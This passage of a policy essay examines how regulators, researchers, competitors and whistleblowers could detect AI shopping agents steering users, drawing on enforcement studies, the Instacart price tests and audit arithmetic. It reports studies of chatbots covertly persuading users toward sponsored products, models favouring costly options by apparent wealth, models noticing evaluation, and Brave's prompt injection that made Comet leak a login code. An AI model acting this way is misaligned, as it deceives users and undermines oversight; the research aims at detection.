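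Jackson and Roe also replaced the formal measure of public enforcement with money and staff, but still measured private enforcement by the rules on paper. A fair test would also count the lawyers who bring investor suits, or the money they recover. Formal rules don't show how much enforcement takes place. France's regulator looked stronger on paper than its budget implied, and liability rules will look ineffective if nobody uses them. I therefore put more weight on the positive finding for public enforcement than on the poor result for liability rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024), a summary of a review of this literature, reports that later studies have also contradicted the 2006 finding that public enforcement has negligible effects.

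Stock market size is weak evidence of whether anyone would catch a shopping agent steering users. The more useful lesson is to assess regulators by their resources as well as their legal powers. The CMA's ability to find steering depends on how many people it employs to test agents and how much they can spend, whatever fines it can impose. A consumer group with a legal right to sue would also need a budget for test accounts.

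One criticism of private securities suits does not apply to suits by an agent's users. When a company pays damages to shareholders, the money often comes from its other shareholders, who were equally innocent, and the managers responsible pay little. Jackson and Roe consider this a serious defect. Most users of a shopping agent do not own shares in the company that operates it, so damages paid to them would be a real transfer from the operator.

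Public and private enforcers also tend to pursue different securities cases. *The road not taken* compares SEC enforcement actions with securities class actions and finds that the SEC's cases involve larger and longer misreporting, while the private suits produce larger settlements. This is consistent with the SEC using its limited staff on the most serious violations and private lawyers choosing cases by how much they might recover. If the same pattern held for AI agents, regulators might leave a $4 million steering case to private plaintiffs, even though those plaintiffs would have more trouble discovering it than regulators would.

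### Private antitrust cases

Price-fixing is closer to steering than securities fraud is, because customers may not know they are being overcharged. In *Benefits From Private Antitrust Enforcement*, Lande and Davis (2008) examined forty of the largest recent successful private antitrust cases in the US. Private lawyers first uncovered almost half of the violations, and many of the others involved both private and government efforts. Lande and Davis also compared the money recovered in these cases with the criminal antitrust fines that the Justice Department obtained over the same period, allowing for prison sentences. They concluded that private lawsuits probably deter more antitrust violations than criminal enforcement does.

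That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Lande and Davis chose large successes, so their study cannot show how often private suits fail or how many lawful practices they discourage. Adding up payments also doesn't show how many violations they prevented. Both researchers held positions at the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that supported the study. Still, their critics had offered little data. Davis and Lande's later paper, *Towards an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, describes their study of the forty cases as apparently the only systematic attempt to collect information about a significant number of private antitrust actions.

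Kauper and Snyder found that less than 20% of private antitrust suits filed between 1976 and 1983 followed a government case. A common objection to private enforcement is that plaintiffs wait for the government to prove a violation and then sue for damages. The law professor John Coffee held this view in 1983 but had dropped it by 1986, after Kauper and Snyder's research. Lande and Davis also cite the 20% figure, though in their own sample the government had at least some part in uncovering more than half of the violations.

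The figures probably differ because the studies count different cases. Kauper and Snyder's figure covers all private suits, including small business disputes that would not interest a prosecutor. Lande and Davis looked only at the largest recoveries, and a government investigation probably makes a large recovery more likely. The 20% figure is also more than forty years old. Private plaintiffs appear to discover many antitrust violations themselves but to rely more heavily on the government in the biggest cases.

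A suit that follows a government case raises the sanction S but not the detection probability p. This could be valuable where the public authority is good at obtaining evidence but cannot impose a fine, as is true of the FTC for a first violation of Section 5. The FTC could demand the shopping company's records and expose the steering, and a class action could then make the company pay.

However, the payment might be too small. US antitrust law gives successful plaintiffs three times their loss, but Lande and Davis believe that few cases settle for more than the loss. A settlement that only compensates users would not deter the steering unless p is at least 75%.

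Private lawyers uncovered half of the antitrust violations that Lande and Davis studied, but they would probably uncover a smaller share of steering cases. A manufacturer that buys the same chemical every month can notice that all its suppliers have raised their prices together. It has invoices, and the overcharge may be large enough to justify hiring an economist. Someone who buys a kettle through an agent has no other purchases to compare it with, and any overcharge is probably too small to justify hiring an economist.

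### Whistleblower suits and the government's role in them

The False Claims Act combines private and public enforcement. It lets a private person, called a relator, sue a company on the US government's behalf for defrauding the government. This is called a qui tam suit. A defendant found liable owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a successful relator typically receives 15% to 30% of the recovery. The Justice Department can take over the suit, leave the relator to continue alone, or have it dismissed.

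Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the most in any year, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record, set a year earlier, was 980. The department's *Fraud Statistics* contains the full figures, which go back to October 1986, just after Congress increased the rewards.

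| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 1987 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| New government matters without a relator | 401 | 7,573 |
| Settlements and judgments in qui tam suits that the government joined or otherwise pursued | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Settlements and judgments in qui tam suits that it declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Settlements and judgments without a relator | $1.55 billion | $24.7 billion |
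| Awards to relators | $0.33 billion | $10.0 billion |

Qui tam suits account for 71% of the total since 1986. This somewhat overstates their share, because until October 2019 the figures left out some cases that regional federal prosecutors handled without a relator. Still, who starts cases has changed sharply since fiscal 1987, when there were 31 qui tam suits and 340 government matters. The rewards clearly persuaded people to come forward, although the amount of fraud detected may not have risen as much as the number of filings.

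Most of the qui tam money came from cases in which the government took part. Suits that it declined produced only 13% of the total since 1986. Their share was 43% in 2025, but would have been about 18% without a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the year's total includes this verdict, which the company has appealed and the government has not collected. *Key Takeaways from DOJ's FY 2025 False Claims Act Report* (2026), by the lawyers Thomas, Sweet and colleagues, lists it among the cases the government declined.

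The awards to relators also suggest that much of the $2.29 billion had not been collected, because the government calculates awards on money it has collected. In 2025, relators in declined suits received $44 million, less than 2% of that total. In 2022, when declined suits produced $1.2 billion, more than joined suits did, relators received 29%. So relators can sometimes win very large cases alone, but the 2025 figures are weak evidence that they now do so regularly.

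David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, has studied about 4,000 qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011. According to a Stanford Law School profile of his work, roughly 90% of the suits the Justice Department joined succeeded, and roughly 90% of those it declined to join failed. The department may choose stronger cases, or its participation may help cases succeed. It can work directly with the defrauded agency to find evidence, and the defendant may fear losing all future government business.

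Both explanations seem to be partly right. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, concludes that the department's choices are related to merit but are also affected by other considerations, including a shortage of staff. The department was less likely to join a suit against one of the 100 largest US companies or a leading defence contractor, so a suit that it declines is not necessarily weak. Engstrom's sample excludes about 3,000 suits that were still under court seal, and he thinks it overrepresents cases that the government joined.

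The department made almost no use of its power to dismiss bad suits. Engstrom examined 460 cases in detail and found no dismissals by the department. A search of the court records for all 4,000 cases found about 30. Officials explained that they did not routinely spend resources on proving that a suit was frivolous. The department did have some informal influence, because some relators dropped their suits after learning that it would not join. But a regulator asked to screen private suits over AI agents would likely face the same problem that Jackson and Roe identified with formal powers, which is that the regulator needs enough staff to use them.

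Engstrom's findings on specialists are more encouraging for private monitoring. Critics complain about professional relators, who file repeatedly and often investigate companies from outside instead of exposing their own employers. These relators account for nearly a fifth of qui tam filings. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) found that repeat relators win less often than people who sue once, but recover substantially more when they win. Law firms that specialise in qui tam suits win more often than less experienced firms and expose larger frauds.

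A firm that tested shopping agents for a living would resemble these repeat relators. It could learn which prompts reveal steering and reuse its test accounts against several operators. However, professional relators sometimes work from information they obtained from the government, while the firm would have to produce its own data because there is no comparable public record of what shopping agents recommend to different users.

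Tushnet (2012), in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, notes Engstrom's finding that business competitors often succeed as relators but win small amounts. Engstrom suggests that they may use the claim as part of a wider commercial dispute and care less about the award's size. This fits the mixed motives of the store that sells the $45 kettle.

The False Claims Act would rarely apply to AI agents. It could cover an agent that inflates a hospital's bills to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, if the company responsible acted knowingly. It does not cover overcharges to private shoppers. If Congress passed a similar law for consumers, the steering operator would owe $12 million before penalties, and the relator would receive between $1.8 million and $3.6 million. Steering would stop being profitable once the detection probability, p, reached 0.25, so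 the reward would have to raise it fivefold from 0.05. That might be realistic if employees knew about the steering. If they didn't, the reward would have to compensate outsiders for searching and for the risk of finding nothing.

### Consumer law in Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany leaves much of the enforcement of its law on unfair commercial practices to competitors and associations. One such association, the Wettbewerbszentrale, dates from 1912 and has the support of over 1,000 companies and about 800 chambers and business associations. Its *Position Paper regarding the Consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) describes how it first sends a company a formal warning with a deadline and asks it to sign a promise to stop, with a penalty for any repeat. If the company refuses, the association seeks an injunction. Some claimants have abused such warnings to collect fees, but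 the procedure can stop a practice without a lawsuit or any action by a regulator.

The association's cases cover many forms of manipulative online design. It challenged a booking site that claimed a hotel had only one room left when the hotel was still offering others elsewhere. In 2025 it won a case against a seller that kept the same price after its Black Friday countdown expired, though the seller has appealed. Other German rulings have covered a ticket site that repeatedly pressed customers to buy insurance and a retailer that made customers view two more offers before confirming their order.

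Court proceedings in these cases were fairly quick. The association cites seven regional court judgments on online design and pricing. Going by the German file numbers, which include the year the court registered the case, one judgment came in the year of registration, five came the next year and one came two years after registration. The association selected these cases, and appeals take longer. Many disputes also end with a signed promise before reaching a judge.

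*Enforcing Unfair Competition Law Against AI-Driven Dark Patterns* reports that the UK's CMA has had an enforcement programme for manipulative online design since 2022. In November 2025, seven months after it gained the power to impose fines for consumer law violations, the CMA opened its first investigations under that power. It investigated eight companies, partly to determine whether retailers' time-limited sales had ended when advertised, and sent letters to 100 others. Germany's Wettbewerbszentrale, by contrast, says it handles numerous cases every day. A warning letter takes much less work than an investigation, so comparing the number of cases doesn't show which system achieves more, but the German system seems able to handle a larger number of simple violations.

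A German company that signs the promise usually pays only legal costs for a first violation and owes the penalty only if it repeats the practice, whereas the CMA can fine a company the first time. As with an injunction, the company keeps its past gains, so the promise would be a poor deterrent for steering that nobody notices for two years. It works better for a fake countdown, which any competitor can see and record before the company has gained much.

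Unlike a private association, the CMA can also demand an operator's data. This power matters little for a countdown or a pre-ticked box, because a court can decide from a screenshot whether either is misleading. It is likely to matter more for personalised agents, where the evidence is in how the agent's behaviour differs between users.

The European Commission asked whether the EU needed new rules on unfair personalisation, meaning behaviour that varies with the user, so that no user sees what others see. The Wettbewerbszentrale replied that, despite its extensive casework, it could not confirm a significant number of "demonstrable" unfair practices in this area, and that existing law was sufficient. Such practices may be rare, but the association would report the same thing if they were common and well hidden, because it learns of violations from what people can see. It also depends on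 businesses for support, and it opposed new rules on several other subjects in the same paper. More casework of the same kind cannot settle whether these practices are rare. Someone would have to send identical requests from different accounts and compare the results.

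## Tests of whether outsiders can detect misconduct by personalised systems

In September 2025, three US organisations ran a comparison of this kind on groceries. Consumer Reports (a nonprofit that tests products), Groundwork Collaborative (an economic think tank) and More Perfect Union (a nonprofit news organisation) recruited volunteers to check whether Instacart, a platform for ordering groceries from stores such as Safeway and Target, shows everyone the same prices. The volunteers tested a pricing system rather than an AI agent, since they followed a fixed shopping list and nothing chose products for them. But the difficulty was the same as in the kettle case, because no shopper can see another shopper's screen.

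### The Instacart price tests

The researchers knew roughly where to look because Instacart had bought Eversight, a pricing software company, in 2022, and its website included this statement for retailers: "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

In *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), Groundwork Collaborative describes five tests, at two Target stores and three Safeway stores. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots of the prices but did not buy anything. In the fifth, 14 of the shoppers whose data the researchers used sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., so their location could not explain any differences. In all, 437 people submitted prices, but many had missed items or picked the wrong size or store, and the researchers analysed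 only 193 submissions.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of the shoppers and $4.89 for 62%. Most shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. Volunteers' mistakes or price changes during the call could not easily explain this pattern.

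The cheapest and most expensive baskets in a test differed by about 7%. The researchers applied this to the $17,424 a year that Instacart estimates a household of four spends on groceries, and concluded that the differences could cost such a household about $1,200 a year. The household would lose that much only if it paid the high price every week, but it might be in an expensive group one week and a cheap one the next. Each volunteer priced one basket once, so the tests can't show how long anyone stayed in a group.

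Instacart replied that most customers saw the standard price. It said that ten retail partners were running short tests that assigned customers at random and used no personal or demographic data. The researchers could not refute this. They checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted what people paid, and found only small differences that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that Instacart was telling the truth, because the sample was small and lacked shopping histories for the Safeway tests. In slides published by the UN trade body UNCTAD, Consumer Reports later contrasted Instacart's reply with its patents, but a patent only describes what a company could do.

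The volunteers showed that prices differed but not why. The reason matters much more for the kettle agent, because it is exploiting its users if it chooses kettles based on whether they compare prices, but is only unhelpful if it chooses at random.

Consumer Reports published the findings on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December. Retailers and brands can still test different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart denied that the tests had been "dynamic pricing" (Fortune, 2025), although its website had used that phrase to sell Eversight to retailers.

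Public authorities soon followed. By 17 December the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). On 8 January New York's attorney general asked the company about its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, under a new state law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. The House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an inquiry in March. In August the FTC proposed a policy under which hiding the use of personal data to set a price may be unfair or deceptive if consumers reasonably expect the price not to depend on such data. The previous December, Instacart had also agreed to refund customers $60 million in a separate FTC settlement over delivery charges and subscriptions.

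Private legal action was slower and less direct. The law firm Kahn Swick & Foti announced an investigation of Instacart in its *Governance & Derivative*, citing the $60 million settlement and the FTC's demand. Like most of the firms in the corporate fraud research, it reacted to a public signal from others.

Publicity ended the price tests before any court or authority had ruled on them. It worked against a well-known company whose customers could see the problem at once by comparing two screenshots. It would probably work less well against a little-known shopping service, or where the evidence is a statistical difference between groups of users. Foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, paid for part of the investigation, which also fits the theory that groups with donors can afford to look for violations that law firms would ignore.

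### What users notice for themselves

An audit would be less necessary if users could tell when an agent was steering them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,012 people who often read ebooks. Each participant chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

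| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

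The detection score is an average over all participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they saw no bias. Most failures occurred because participants didn't suspect anything. In the open persuasion group, only 22.3% reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored 80% of the time.

A company with a million users might receive many complaints even if only a small share of users became suspicious. But people also suspect systems that have little effect on their choices. When the chatbot hid its intentions, 14.6% of participants reported bias. The published scores imply that about 12% of the search engine users did too, although ranking sponsored books higher had no significant effect on what they chose. A consumer group that counted complaints would struggle to tell the two systems apart.

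The chatbot sold fewer sponsored books when it concealed its aim, so an operator that fears detection might steer users less. But even the concealed version raised the share of sponsored choices from 22.4% to 40.7%, which would be a worthwhile gain if each one earned a commission.

The labels and the warning had little effect on choices. This is a problem for the FTC's proposed policy on steering, which lets an operator avoid deceiving users by giving them adequate notice. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024) had found something similar in an experiment with 179 people, some of whom used a chatbot that worked personalised adverts into its answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no adverts.

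People are much better at detecting crude promotion. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants overwhelmingly recognised manipulation when a chatbot answered a question about sleep by recommending particular Amazon products. But those recommendations were unsolicited. Someone who asks a shopping agent for a kettle expects a product, so a sponsored kettle doesn't stand out.

Salvi and his co-authors also tried to measure whether the steering made people worse off by offering each participant a dollar for the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. In the persuasion groups, that share fell by about five percentage points once people learned about the steering. A plaintiff could use a study like this to show that a chatbot changed what people bought, but would still need separate evidence that they had lost money.

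### Audits of chatbots and shopping agents

Researchers can learn more than users because they can ask the same question many times and vary one thing at a time. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend flights. The instructions said that the company earned commissions from certain airlines and encouraged the models to favour those airlines. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

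The researchers also varied hints about the customer's occupation and wealth. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of the customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% and 27%, respectively. Nobody had told the models to treat rich and poor customers differently, so an agent could discriminate like this even if there were no instruction for an investigator to find.

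These tests show what models do when given a reason to steer, but they don't measure how often companies do it. The researchers also knew which flight was better for the customer because they had designed the choice. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of how websites can steer AI agents, also sets up the choice in advance, picking the favoured products at random but always excluding the one that suits the user best. An auditor of a commercial agent has to work out which products the operator favours and what a neutral agent would have recommended.

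It is difficult for outsiders to detect whether an agent treats users differently, because its answers vary widely even when the same question is repeated. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search, three times each. On average, only 18% of all the products ChatGPT named across two answers to the same question appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, if an agent recommends different kettles to two users, that is almost no evidence that it is treating them differently.

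They also tested whether auditors can use the developer interface, or API, through which software sends questions directly to a model. This is much cheaper than automating a consumer website. But when they sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and its API a fraction of a second apart, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. For Gemini the figure was 15%. Even thousands of API tests may therefore be poor evidence of what consumers see. The website tests were also limited, because the researchers used fresh, logged-out sessions. Those sessions have no purchase history, so the tests could not detect an agent that steers people according to what they bought before.

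Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, studied adverts that reach agents before they reach people. Agents often get product information from outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026 the researchers contacted 332,130 server addresses and could inspect 101,363. They found evidence of adverts on 579 of these, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the adverts were explicitly labelled "sponsored", and 65% of the advert links hid where they led.

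This audit covered a huge number of servers at low cost, and it found a practice that no shopper could have seen. But another 159,724 addresses required a login, and the researchers could not tell who had inserted 42% of the adverts. They also examined only the servers, so they did not test whether an agent passes the label on to its user, drops it or ignores the advert altogether. Pouryousef and his co-authors counted adverts, most of which are lawful if properly disclosed, so the 0.57% is not a rate of misconduct.

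To find personalised treatment, auditors need accounts that differ in a controlled way. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used this method on TikTok in December 2025. The study created pairs of automated accounts, one posing as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a young adult, gave them a day of browsing to establish their interests, and then compared the adverts they received. The same method would suit the kettle agent, but software is a poor replacement for real shoppers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that simulated users are not generally a reliable guide to how people behave.

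### How many sessions an audit needs

The number of tests an auditor needs depends heavily on what they are looking for. For example, an agent might buy something its user never asked for in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. Anyone who sees this will recognise it as a fault. The chance of missing it in n random sessions is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 sessions, so an auditor who runs that many has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

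If only 2% of users are exposed to the fault, and it still occurs in 1 in 1,000 of their sessions, the chance of seeing it in a random session is 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000. The auditor then needs about 150,000 sessions.

Those sessions also have to come from many different users. If an auditor ran all 150,000 from 50 accounts, there would be a 36% chance that none of the accounts belonged to the exposed group, and running more sessions from those accounts would then reveal nothing. An auditor who knew which users were exposed could imitate them and would need only 3,000 sessions. An employee could provide that information by telling a consumer group, for example, that "it only happens to people who never compare prices".

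Steering is harder to detect than a wrong purchase because a single session proves nothing. Even an honest agent will sometimes leave out a cheaper kettle. Suppose it does so in 5% of sessions with users who compare prices, and the auditor suspects that the rate is 6% for users who don't. By the usual convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of sessions required in each group is then

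n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94] ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

An auditor who doesn't know which characteristic matters needs more sessions. If the auditor checks twenty characteristics, such as age, location and type of phone, chance alone will produce about one apparent difference. The simplest correction for this raises the requirement to about 15,500 sessions per group.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Sessions needed |
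|---|---|
| One sighting of a fault in 1 of 1,000 sessions | 3,000 |
| One sighting when only 2% of users are exposed | 150,000 |
| A rise in steering from 5% to 6% | 8,150 per group |
| The same rise, after checking twenty characteristics | 15,500 per group |
| A rise from 49% to 64%, the average gap by apparent wealth in Wu and colleagues | 160 per group |
| A rise from 27% to 74%, the gap for Gemini 3 Pro | 15 per group |

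Outsiders can detect large differences with a small sample. The Instacart volunteers succeeded with 193 usable submissions because most items had several prices. An operator that steers users only slightly, or steers only a few of them, is much less likely to be caught. Gross misconduct may also come to light without an audit, as when a company discovers that an agent has broken into its systems.

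The cost of each session determines who can afford the larger audits. In the $4 million steering case, a law firm that expected a quarter of the award could spend at most $1 million. If it needed 150,000 sessions, it could spend less than $7 on each, even with no other expenses. Automated accounts might cost less than that, but an hour of a volunteer's time on a video call would cost more if the firm had to pay for it. Testing an agent that completes purchases is even more expensive, unless the auditor can cancel the orders.

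### Other obstacles for outsiders

The arithmetic assumes that the system stays the same during the audit, but companies replace models every few months. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tried to reproduce the flight experiment within weeks of its publication. Only two of the OpenAI models could be rerun through a current account, so the rest of the study used open-source models, which anyone can keep and run. The results were close to the original. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that upgrades from the same provider changed how shopping agents chose products. A plaintiff may therefore have to prove what an agent did a year earlier when nobody outside the company can still run that version.

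*Just Ask for a Table* also found a simple defence. When users of the open-source models asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47. An auditor could look for steering in the same way, by asking the agent for a table and checking whether it supports the agent's first recommendation. This would fail if the model also left the $45 kettle out of the table.

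Outsiders also lack logs. They can save the agent's answers but not the operator's instructions to it, the options it rejected or the user data it consulted. A plaintiff needs these to show where the steering came from. Users often have no record except a receipt. A court can order the company to produce its records once a lawsuit is under way, but the plaintiff needs some evidence to get that far.

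Many companies' terms of service forbid automated access, false accounts or the bulk collection of answers. US researchers who break these terms are in less danger of prosecution than they once were. In 2020, in Sandvig v. Barr, a case about researchers who wanted to create fictitious profiles to test job websites for discrimination, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Technical barriers also limit testing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a modified browser tool and a changing set of Dutch home internet addresses, but said they tested only some of their questions partly because it was difficult to collect data from consumer websites.

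Stores have a different problem, because an agent that uses an ordinary web browser can look just like a person. The store with the $45 kettle may not know that an agent visited, let alone whose agent it was, in which case it cannot tell that one operator's agent keeps passing over its product.

Finally, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The company admitted this in 2015, after independent researchers had measured the exhaust on the road. An operator could similarly recognise an auditor's accounts by their age, internet addresses or lack of purchases, and language models can sometimes detect from a conversation that they are being evaluated. The best protection is to recruit real customers, as the Instacart researchers did, because their behaviour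 is difficult to distinguish from that of other customers.

### What regulators can demand

A regulator can avoid most of these obstacles by asking the operator for its records. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Uber, Delta and Walmart, to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. The FTC could issue these orders without suspecting any of the companies of a violation. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that each company has 45 days to respond, and that the FTC can ask a federal court to compel an answer. Instacart's answer should help show whether it assigned prices at random, which the volunteers could not determine.

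Logs would also let a regulator detect small differences. Suppose it obtained one session from each of a million users, half of whom compare prices. If the rates in the two groups were 5% and 6%, the gap would be about 22 times its standard error, leaving no real doubt that it existed. The regulator could then require the operator to run the same request twice, changing only the stored purchase history. That would show whether the history caused the difference, even if the agent had learned the steering in training.

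However, the FTC had this power throughout the three years between Instacart's purchase of Eversight and the volunteers' tests. In July 2024 it announced similar orders to eight firms that supply pricing technology, including Mastercard and Revionics. It did not send them to the companies that set the prices, and Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration later shelved the investigation. One case can't show who usually detects such conduct first, but here outsiders with no legal powers found the price differences before the FTC, which could have demanded the records, began investigating Instacart.

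Regulators may also struggle to interpret what they receive. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments currently have trouble providing, and that occasional inspections are badly suited to systems that act continuously. A regulator that relies on company disclosures is also limited by what the companies themselves know. If a shopping company never recorded which kettles its agent considered, it can't produce that record when ordered to.

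The EU's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders part of the regulator's access by letting approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The designation also subjects ChatGPT to yearly independent audits. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, so this access is untested for ChatGPT. It will not help most private plaintiffs, because researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, which excludes a rival store or a law firm. The rules also normally apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they would not cover a small shopping agent.

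### Proposals for improving detection

**Data donation.** Users can give researchers copies of their own sessions, which could make the largest audit in the table practical. If 1,500 people each donated 100 sessions, researchers would have 150,000 sessions. About 30 of the donors would belong to the exposed 2% of users, and the chance of at least one sighting would be about 94%. Donation works best for faults that are obvious from a single record. Donors' requests differ too much to reveal steering by comparison, so volunteers would have to send identical requests from their own accounts.

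Donors are also self-selected, and they may withhold the conversations that matter because people tell agents private things. Companies can also obstruct donation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts they saw. EU data protection law makes donation harder to block by giving people a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them. US federal law has no general equivalent.

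**Legal protection for researchers.** A statutory safe harbour could, at little public cost, prevent companies from suing people who test agents in good faith, protect users' privacy and do no damage. It would be much more useful if it also stopped companies from closing test accounts, since researchers cannot test agents without them. Protection drafted for security research may be too narrow, because steering a shopper is not a security flaw. Legislators would also have to decide whether competitors qualify. Competitors often have the strongest incentive to look for misconduct, but some would use the protection to copy a rival's product.

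**Agent identifiers.** An agent could attach a signed code to each request it sends to a website, identifying the company that operates it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and the payment company Visa both introduced such schemes in 2025. Identifiers would help most with tracing, especially when an agent damages something and nobody knows who operates it. They would also help competitors detect steering. The store with the $45 kettle could compare how often two operators' agents buy after viewing its page, and a busy store would collect 8,150 visits from each without paying for tests.

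The store still couldn't see which users the agents were shopping for, or tell steering from an honest preference for another kettle. It might also use the identifiers to block agents that find its customers better prices elsewhere. To disclose paid placement, Pouryousef and his colleagues propose that servers label each paid item with the advertiser, the reason it was selected and the destination of its link, so that the user's software can display this information whatever the agent says. Auditors could then compare the labels with the links. But an operator that already hides its commissions has little reason to declare them unless the law requires it.

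*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues for agents that users control themselves, and suggests that these could watch commercial intermediaries for predatory behaviour. For example, such an agent could repeat a user's request for a kettle on several services and report whether a cheaper one was available. Enforcers funded by court awards are bad at continuous monitoring, but an agent would do it at little cost to the user. It would need other companies to give it access to their services.

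**Incident reports.** The law could require developers to report serious failures to a public authority. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The EU's AI Act has similar duties for the most capable models and, once the postponed rules apply, for high-risk systems. These laws cover harms such as deaths, major property damage and loss of control over a model, so developers would not have to report an overcharge on a small purchase such as a kettle. California also exempts the reports from its public records law. Private enforcers would see only a yearly anonymised summary, which would rarely be enough to start a case.

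A reporting duty also does nothing about harm the company hasn't noticed. For steering, it would be more useful to require operators by law to test for differences between users and report the results. This would resemble auditors' duty to look for fraud, which seems to have led them to detect more of it.

**Whistleblower protection.** Employees can report the facts that are hardest for outsiders to discover, such as which users an agent targets. California's 2025 act protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act, and the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of other violations. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of consumer law and the AI Act.

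However, these laws mostly protect employees who report internally or to a public authority. The EU directive treats going to a journalist or a consumer association as public disclosure, which it protects only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have received a report and failed to act. An engineer who knows why the kettle agent favours certain stores would therefore be safer telling a regulator than the group that might sue. Protection may not be enough anyway, since the research on corporate fraud found an apparent effect from rewards but none from protection. A reward for exposing violations of consumer law would probably do more, and it could be paid whether a public authority or a private plaintiff brought the case.

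## Lawsuits by competing companies and platforms

Competitors don't need a government reward to look for misconduct that loses them customers. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, publicly disclosed a serious flaw in Comet, a rival browser with a built-in AI agent. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent followed the instructions and posted the user's email address and a one-time login code where an attacker could read them. Few customers could have found this flaw, but Brave's staff knew how browsers work, had the time to test one, and were developing a competing agent.

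Large platforms can also recognise agents in their own traffic. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Comet did not identify itself to Amazon, but Amazon blocked it by its digital fingerprint, the technical traits that distinguish one program from another.

Competitors often have enough at stake to sue as well. Suppose the agent in the $4 million steering case takes 50,000 sales from the store with the $45 kettle, and the store would have made $6 on each. Each shopper has lost $4, but the store has lost $300,000, which is enough to justify hiring a lawyer and an economist.

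However, the competitor will sue over its own $300,000, and an agent that costs it money is sometimes good for shoppers. Amazon's case against Perplexity, the maker of Comet, is the best-known lawsuit over an AI agent and may be an example.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

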